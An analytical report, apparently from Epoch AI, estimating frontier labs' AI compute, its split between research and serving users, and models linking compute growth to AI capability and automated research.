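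The estimate for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's guess, in a memo to its investors, that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Roughly half of that probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which compute less per watt than Nvidia's latest. Allowing for the mix gives about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.19 million in all. OpenAI had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity, but the sites Amazon built are consistent with the figure. New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the time, a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses had another 200,000, and Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. The figure is harder to square with Anthropic's spending, which was only about 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, although the memo implies Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain part of the gap.

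Epoch AI estimates how many chips Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use by taking a share of each parent company's total. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the half that goes to Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%, or 1.58 million. The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, as is the assumption that Meta's lab uses about half of Meta's chips, with the rest used to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

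| Lab | Median, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip fleet and an assumed split |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo on its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip fleet and an assumed split |
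| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | company statements about Colossus 1 and 2 |

The order of the top two could easily be the other way round. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more secure, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

### The labs' share of the world's chips

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI estimates the world total from chipmakers' sales. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the method, which uses earnings reports and other disclosures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips had not yet been fully installed. About 16 million were running if a chip takes one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if it takes two.

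The five labs used 38% of the world's running AI compute if the total was 16 million, and 51% if it was 12 million. In May, before the September estimates, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half. The newer medians are consistent with that if chips take about one quarter to go into service, but they put the share very slightly above half if chips take two. The count leaves out Chinese labs and whatever Amazon and Microsoft use for their own models, so the share for all developers near the frontier would be somewhat higher.

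DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI mostly use chips that their parent companies own. Cloud companies can speed up frontier AI indirectly only through labs that rent chips, which at this scale means OpenAI and Anthropic. Together, these two labs had 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18–24% of the AI compute running worldwide. The five biggest owners held 71% of the world's AI compute. Excluding Meta's 10%, the other four, the hyperscalers, owned roughly 61%. If the hyperscalers put their chips into service at the same pace as other owners, the two labs used at most 30–40% of the hyperscalers' running compute. The true figure is lower, because OpenAI also rented from CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company.

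Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, and models for images, video, biology and robotics. Some of it runs frontier models on chips the labs don't control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, using chips that may be equivalent to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI doesn't pay for them and probably can't switch them to research. Anthropic pays for the chips its cloud partners use to sell access to its models, about a tenth of its compute, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total.

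These shares cover all chips in service, old and new. The labs' share of the chips added in 2025 was higher. During that year, the combined total for OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 0.6 million H100-equivalents to 2.9 million. The world's stock roughly tripled, so if it ended the year at 16 million, it had grown by nearly 11 million. Most of that increase went to other users, but the two labs took about 22% of it, twice their 11% share of the stock at the start of the year.

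No comparable count exists for 2026, but the available evidence suggests that their share has kept rising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has gained about 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, and New Carlisle grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. Together, those additions equal 40% of Anthropic's fleet last December. SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use in mid-2026, after renting out Colossus 1. Even Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October.

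Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI infers that, with newer chips, the labs' computing power will grow roughly fourfold, while the world's total has been growing 2.6-fold to threefold a year. If all of this holds, the two labs will end the year with 24% to 38% of the world's running compute.

### Research and serving users

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. An even split would put research at about $8 billion of its $16.3 billion compute bill, and about 900,000 H100-equivalents of the chips it had at the end of the year. The research share was higher in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion of a reported $6.8 billion on research compute.

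Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute spending to research. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a split of about 60 to 40. The research figure comes from press reports of Anthropic's training spending. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that the direct cost of serving customers was 60% of the company's $4.5 billion in revenue. Counting all of that cost as compute may slightly overstate inference spending.

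Anthropic's prospectus has since provided better data. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more on research compute in those six months, over $4.45 billion, than in all of 2025.

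OpenAI's research share fell from about three-quarters to half as its products reached around a billion people, while Anthropic's rose from 60% to perhaps two-thirds. The evidence for DeepMind is only indirect. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of costs in 2025 in a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. Epoch AI infers from this that DeepMind's research used on the order of a million H100-equivalents, but the category also includes salaries and legal costs.

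If the split in spending also applies to chips, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, or 10–13% of the world's running compute. By the median estimates, the two labs rented at most 30–40% of the four hyperscalers' running compute, and their research used at most 16–22% of that same total. This is a minority of the buildout, but it is a very large amount of research compute for two companies and several times more than they had a year before.

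"Research" in these figures includes a lot of inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. During one week in July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week is a short sample, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Counting all inference as customer use will increasingly understate how much compute goes to research.

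Customer demand could still push labs to move chips from research to serving users. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows only three- to fourfold. Anthropic, however, devoted a smaller share of its compute to customers in early 2026 than in 2025, even though its first-half revenue rose about 14-fold.

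Better hardware for serving may be part of the reason. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, world capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing power grew 2.6-fold. Serving a model often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it does arithmetic. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, so they understate how much more work the newest chips can do for customers. A lab can therefore serve more people while giving up fewer research chips than the count implies.

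### The final training run

The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of research compute, though people who say that a data center is for "training" usually mean these runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their research spending to offer shares in Hong Kong.

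| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

None of the three disclosed what its final runs cost. Denain and Wu started from estimates of the FLOPs behind each released model and converted them to dollars:

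cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on Nvidia's H800, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, needs about 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $2.2 million. For the Chinese companies, the two researchers assumed utilization of about 15% to 35% in pretraining, lower utilization in reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They matched each period of spending with the models released about a quarter later, because labs pay for a model's development months before releasing it.

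The MiniMax figure is the least certain. Much of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the figure to 12.2%, close to those of the other two companies. That is too low, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but keeps the experiments behind them in the total. Still, the estimates would have to be very far off for final runs to be the main expense at any of the three companies.

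Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOPs than of the spending shown in the table, because they keep the hardware busier. A lab pays for a chip by the hour, even when the chip sits idle between experiments or while a researcher looks for a bug. If final runs get 35% of peak speed and all other research gets 15%, a final run with 10% of the budget would perform about 21% of the FLOPs. Experiments and data generation would still use more FLOPs than final runs.

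For OpenAI, the shares can be multiplied together. Its 1.74 million H100-equivalents were about 11% of the 16 million running worldwide. Half of that was for research, and about a tenth of research spending went to final runs:

11% × 1/2 × 1/10 ≈ 0.5%

About 0.5% of the world's AI compute went to training OpenAI models for release, or 0.7% if the world total is 12 million chips. This estimate combines the share of compute used for final training runs in 2024 with chip counts and the share used for research in 2025, and OpenAI may have changed how it develops models in between.

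Training Grok 4 took as much computing as a single H100 would do in 40,000 years, which gives a rough cross-check. A run of that size would use about 4% of the annual capacity of OpenAI's research fleet of 900,000 H100-equivalents, and two would use 9%. But finishing one run in ten weeks would occupy more than a fifth of the fleet for those weeks, so labs still want very large sites even though final runs use a small part of the year's compute.

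The 0.5% figure makes the buildout look almost irrelevant to frontier training because it leaves out the compute for the smaller runs and generated data that a final run depends on. The half of OpenAI's compute that went to research is a more relevant measure, and it was about 5–7% of the world's running compute.

Because final training runs use only a small part of a lab's compute, OpenAI could have lost a quarter of its chips at the end of 2025 and still kept its biggest run at full size by cutting experiments or limiting what users could do. The released model would have been trained with as many FLOPs, but perhaps with worse methods and data. If the hyperscalers' extra capacity affects frontier models, it probably does so more by allowing more experiments and bringing in revenue from users than by making the final run larger.

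### Revenue from users and the research budget

Labs' spending on compute has grown faster than the hyperscalers' capital spending. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's accounts fit the fourfold rate. According to the research firm Sacra, the company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

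Spending and computing power can grow at very different rates. OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 2.4-fold in 2025, while its fleet's computing power more than quadrupled between the start and end of the year, largely because newer chips provided more computing power per dollar. In 2026, some of the increase in spending has gone toward higher prices. Hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% by May, and Anthropic attributed a lower third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

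Anthropic's customers now pay for most of its compute. The company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh's reading of its prospectus (*AI*, 2026). In the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, after paying for compute for both research and serving. On its income statement, which counts costs differently, it still had an operating loss of $1.3 billion. By either measure, customers covered nearly all of the costs. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors.

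Chips that serve users can therefore add to research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent less than a third of $8.9 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of serving compute came with at least $5.50 of revenue. Suppose a lab rents 100 more chips to serve users and earns revenue at that rate. With a fifth of the new revenue, it can rent another 110 chips of the same kind for experiments. Counting the first 100 chips as unrelated to development would miss more than half of their effect.

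But that is an average, and the next customers may pay less than existing ones. Cloud companies also take a share when they sell Claude, and Anthropic has to pay its staff. The loop works only if there is unmet demand at current prices. The shortage of capacity suggests there is, but that could change quickly. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute bill had already fallen from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third.

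OpenAI depended more on investors, at least until recently. Its compute bill for 2025 was larger than its annualized revenue, which was $13 billion that August. By August 2026, its annualized revenue was over $40 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Chip supply is more likely than a lack of investors to limit a lab that can pay for compute from revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and finds that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute.

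### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

A lab can increase its compute faster than the world does only by taking a larger share of the total, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Epoch AI works through a simple example. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year, while the world's total triples. Their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year, so after t years it is:

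20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The labs' share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% in just under five, but these times depend heavily on the growth rates. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, and the labs keep quadrupling theirs each year, their share doubles in about 1.6 years. If the labs slow to threefold growth, doubling takes nearly five years. OpenAI's plans imply some slowing. It has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027, and 12 gigawatts at the end of that year would mean that its power capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2025.

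In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel expect the faster outcome. They argue that the two labs can outbid other chip users because they earn more from each chip. They also expect labs to shift compute from inference to training as AI does more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's split between training and inference in early 2026 fits that expectation, but OpenAI's move toward inference in 2025 does not.

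Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only about as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling the labs' compute, companies would have to more than double spending on chips and data centers every year, even as chips improve. Spending may be near $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks further growth at that pace would be feasible only if AI had begun to dramatically speed up the whole economy. Labs could still improve their models if their compute grew more slowly or stayed fixed.

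As the labs' share of the world's compute grows, the hyperscalers' total spending matters more to them. At the end of 2025, a quarter less compute in the world would not have meant a quarter less for the labs, because they could have taken chips from other users. If 12 million H100-equivalents had been running instead of 16 million, OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed about 24% of them, rather than 18%, to have the same fleet. They would have had to pay more, and some chips were not for rent at any plausible price, since Google and Meta use them to sell advertising. But if the two labs used 80% of the total, losing a quarter of the world's compute would shrink their fleet even if they took every remaining chip.

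## Experiments and models that link compute to capability

Giving a lab more chips advances the frontier only if the extra compute makes its models better. AI models have improved as labs used more compute, but the labs also hired more researchers, found better methods and collected better data over the same years. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers have to vary it while keeping the method fixed.

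### The same method with more training compute

Some developers train several sizes of a model with the same method and release them together. Meta's Llama 3.1 has versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the smallest version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has half a billion. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses these two families to estimate how much ability a developer gains from training compute alone.

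They measured ability by time horizon, which METR, a research group that tests AI agents, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For OpenAI's o3 model, it was about 110 minutes. This is the time a person needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

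Whitfill and his coauthors estimated most of the time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute and fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each family and benchmark. The slope accounted for most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit).

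The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all three Llama models on the same text, so the larger ones had less data per parameter. The ratio of data to parameters has probably been steadier across the models METR has tested. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error. The fit improved to 0.949, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

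The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%, and ten times the compute made it 2.8 times as long. This is direct evidence for the fourth link because the method did not change. However, it comes from only two model families, and neither was at the frontier by the time of the test. Whitfill and colleagues also found that a curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, so the gains may shrink as models get larger.

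Larger training runs also explain only part of the growth in frontier models' horizons. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a slope of 0.45 would lengthen horizons about 1.9-fold a year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold a year. Larger runs therefore account for a little over half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Better methods must explain most of the rest, and finding them also takes compute.

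### More compute on each task

A developer can also keep the trained model fixed and let it work longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, did this across several benchmarks in *More compute, more capability* (2026). Its researchers raised the number of tokens an agent could use on each task and recorded which additional tasks it finished. An agent can use the extra tokens to plan, test its work, fix mistakes or start again.

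On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, measured at 80% reliability, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Twenty times the compute made the horizon seven times as long, with no new training. About 8% of the tasks could be solved only with a budget above 10 million tokens. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

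The gains depend on whether the agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack to see whether it succeeds. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, offers no comparable check, and every model stopped improving on it within its usual budget.

These results imply that serving capacity adds to capability, but a single long task needs little hardware. Assuming two operations per parameter per token, running 50 million tokens through a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could do that in seven hours at 40% of its peak speed, though inference is often less efficient in practice. A lab can therefore find out what its model can do with a large compute budget without a new data center, but it needs one to offer that budget widely. Running 100,000 such tasks a day would keep about 29,000 H100s busy.

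Inference budgets also affect how fast the frontier appears to move. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months with the smaller budget, they would double about every three with the larger one. Some of the capability in recent models is therefore available only to users who can afford to run them for a long time. Those users include the labs, which run agents on their own research.

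### A model of research compute and time horizon

Whitfill and his coauthors built a model that combines the direct effect of larger training runs with the effect of experiments on methods. It uses these quantities:

- *Y* is the 50% time horizon, in minutes.
- *C* is the compute for training runs, in FLOP.
- *E* is the compute for experiments, in FLOP.
- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If *A* rises from 1 to 3, a training run achieves what would have taken three times the compute with the old methods.
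- *γ* is the slope from the Llama and Qwen test, about 0.45. It gives the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more training compute.
- *λ* sets how strongly extra experiments speed up the search for better methods.
- *β* sets how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

The horizon depends on the product of methods and training compute, so doubling either has the same effect:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ

Methods improve at a rate that depends on experiments and on how far they have already come:

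dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of *A*, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate rises with experimental compute and falls as past progress accumulates. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times that of *E*. At recent rates, settling takes months rather than years.

Write *g* for a growth rate on the logarithmic scale. If experiments and training runs keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, *g*(research). The result is:

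g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(research)

Everything before the last term is constant, so growth in the horizon is proportional to growth in research compute. Suppose a lab's research compute has been growing fourfold a year and slows to twofold. Its growth rate halves, from ln 4 (1.39) to ln 2 (0.69). Horizon growth also halves, so a horizon that doubled every 7 months now doubles every 14.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill earlier estimated λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. At that value, experiments contribute almost as much to horizon growth as larger training runs do. If a lab short of chips kept its final training runs growing at the previous rate but halved the growth rate of its experiments, horizon growth would fall by about a quarter.

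The formula also covers a lab that has less compute than it might have had but expands just as fast. Once methods have adjusted, the horizon depends only on research compute, so the lab reaches each milestone when its compute reaches the required level. If compute grows fourfold a year, a lab with half the compute reaches each milestone six months late, and one with a quarter less is about two and a half months late. These delays assume that the lab finds its own improvements. A lab that can copy methods from better-equipped rivals would lose less time, but a shortage that affected every lab would leave fewer methods to copy.

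### The forecast and later measurements

To estimate the effect of a slowdown in compute growth, Whitfill and his coauthors used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending through 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of FLOPs a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate. In this scenario, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI agents can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the old trend continued.

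The delay is longer for harder goals, because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. One-month tasks at 80% reliability arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The forecast also depends on how it treats the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. The slowdown delays one-week tasks at 50% reliability by two years with a straight-line fit and by seven years with a curved one.

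Since then, time horizons have grown faster than the old trend. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models were probably near or past that length by then. A working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours, which takes ten months at the recent pace and two years at the old one. Even if growth had slowed to one doubling every 14 months in May 2026, models would reach one-month tasks in 2030, so the forecast's date of 2033 now looks too late.

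Recent years also fit the proportional rule less well. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. A horizon that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4.5-fold in 2025. Something besides total compute must have contributed. Labs had only recently begun to put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, and a shift like that can bring a one-time burst of progress. AI may also have begun to make researchers more productive.

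Some of the recent jump may still come from compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Such an increase would make some progress arrive earlier than it otherwise would have, and the company could not keep increasing its compute at that rate. One model is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

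The slowdown has not yet had time to appear. OpenAI's plan for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 is consistent with rapid growth until about 2028, as in the scenario. After that, growth in the labs' compute may fall toward the world's rate. If growth in their research compute fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, then under the rule, horizon growth would slow by a third. A doubling time of three months would lengthen to four and a half months, and one of seven months to ten and a half.

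### Can researchers replace experiments?

The model does not count researchers as an input to the search for better methods. This is a reasonable approximation if compute for experiments is scarce and researchers are plentiful, but it exaggerates the effect of compute if good ideas are scarce.

Whitfill and his coauthors checked this by adding staff to the equation, giving researchers about two-thirds of the weight in finding better methods and experiments one-third. Halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small because larger training runs still affect the horizon directly, and because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, having half the compute would delay progress by about five months, rather than six.

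The version of this check with staff also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, *σ*, is exactly 1. When *σ* is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other, whereas below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

The value of *σ* matters a great deal if AI suddenly supplies a lot of research labor. Suppose a lab gets ten times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments, and the two inputs initially have equal weight. If *σ* is 2.58, the lab's research effort rises 4.6-fold. If *σ* is 0.5, it rises 1.8-fold, and adding even more researchers could never more than double it. If *σ* is zero, it does not rise at all, because the new researchers have no compute to run experiments on.

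Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate *σ* from the choices labs had made. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily a lab could substitute compute for researchers, the more its compute per employee should have grown. They collected data on staff, pay, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

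They analyzed the data in two ways. One counts compute for experiments in FLOPs. The other counts how many experiments near the size of the year's training runs a lab could afford. Training runs grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even as the price of a FLOP fell. The estimates of *σ* are:

| Data used | Compute counted in FLOPs | Compute counted in near-frontier experiments |
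|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The theory doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Researchers can therefore substitute well for compute if experiments can stay small, but not if experiments have to grow with frontier models.

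Whitfill and Wu say the left-hand result has better data, but it is less stable than they suggest. It falls to 0.89 when they change how they calculate compute prices, and a value below 1 means the inputs are complements.

The right-hand result has a more basic problem. The economists had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every lab always used one-third as much compute on experiments as on training runs. OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, so it probably used closer to nine times as much on experiments as on final runs. This error matters if the true ratio changed over time; if the ratio was constant, the error would shift every observation equally. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. This partly fixes the answer in advance, because the estimate is supposed to show how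 labs responded when that number became more expensive to maintain. The economists acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and the only way to be sure is to test it near full size. But researchers already extrapolate from runs far smaller than the frontier, and better theory or AI assistance could make this more reliable. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed for this reason.

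The history of algorithmic progress gives some support to the view that compute limits research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that many improvements in methods help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is training compute. Better methods help only until *A* reaches *T*, after which a lab needs a larger training run to benefit from further improvements.

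However, labs have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected their compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on that growth. Past data cannot show how much they would find, because no leading lab has had to try.

### Research done by AI

AI labor might grow tenfold in a year, which human research staff cannot do. If AI can replace researchers and research labor can replace experiments, progress could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. Economists call this a software-only intelligence explosion. It would weaken the case that the buildout drives frontier AI progress.

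Cunningham and his coauthors, who include Whitfill and Wu, modeled a feedback loop in which better AI raises research effort, more effort improves methods, and better methods make the next AI more capable. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort produces roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that capability rises by 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time either efficiency or training compute grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. For progress to accelerate on fixed compute, each additional point would have to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

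Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. The best Claude model in the comparison was 16 points above the one released with the company's first coding agent in February 2025. Even if AI had no effect before then and the fourfold figure is right, the gain is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's output, though others at METR disagree. A doubling over the same 16 points would be a gain of a little over 4% per point.

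By these estimates, AI is speeding up research but could not sustain an acceleration without more compute. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the current figure may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham list several possible bottlenecks, including experiments and training compute, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

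Chan and his coauthors are more inclined to expect one once AI can do all the research. They rely on estimates of the ratio λ/β, this time with research labor as the input. If AI supplies all the labor, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1, as long as nothing else limits it. Central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

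But the uncertainty is large, and in two of the three fields the 90% interval extends well below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers probably came from extra chips. Chan and colleagues point out that this would make the ratio too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another model of automated research, leaves out experimental compute but notes that it could be a bottleneck.

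Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Chan and his coauthors estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. At half a million tokens per day of a researcher's work, that would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, if AI could do the work at expert level. But AISI found that week-long tasks can take billions of tokens. At one billion for five days of work, the same capacity would support only about 50,000 researchers. AISI counts all the tokens an agent processes, while the half-million estimate counts only those it writes, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two. Either way, a lab with twice the inference capacity can run about twice as many automated researchers.

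Suppose, in the version of the horizon model that includes staff, that AI makes effective research labor grow tenfold a year while compute grows fourfold. If the labor did not depend on chips, a lab with half the compute would fall only about three months behind. But if the lab also has half as many AI researchers, because they run on the same chips, it falls about five months behind, nearly the same delay as with human researchers. In this model, compute still matters when AI speeds up research, and each month of delay means a larger loss of capability.

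The model with staff still assumes a *σ* of 1, and only better data from the labs can show whether that is close to the true value. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how they divide compute among uses and how much of their research budget goes to compute rather than people. Cunningham and his coauthors suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expected little from either increase alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements and that the data centers play a larger role.

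## Statistical estimates of compute's share in AI progress

An experiment like Whitfill's needs several models that differ only in training compute, and frontier labs rarely publish these. To study the frontier, researchers have to use observational data on the benchmark scores, release dates and estimated training compute of models that different companies built in different ways. They estimate how much of the progress came with larger training runs and attribute the rest to better algorithms, a label that also covers better data and training methods.

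The main recent estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, larger training runs and better algorithms each account for about half of the progress. The uncertainty is very large, and even with an exact split, we would not know how much more slowly frontier AI would have advanced with fewer chips.

### Putting models on one scale

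A benchmark is useful only while models get some of its questions right and some wrong. A 2023 model scores close to zero on today's hardest mathematics tests, and a 2026 model scores close to 100% on the tests of 2023, so no single test covers the whole period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is:

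score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

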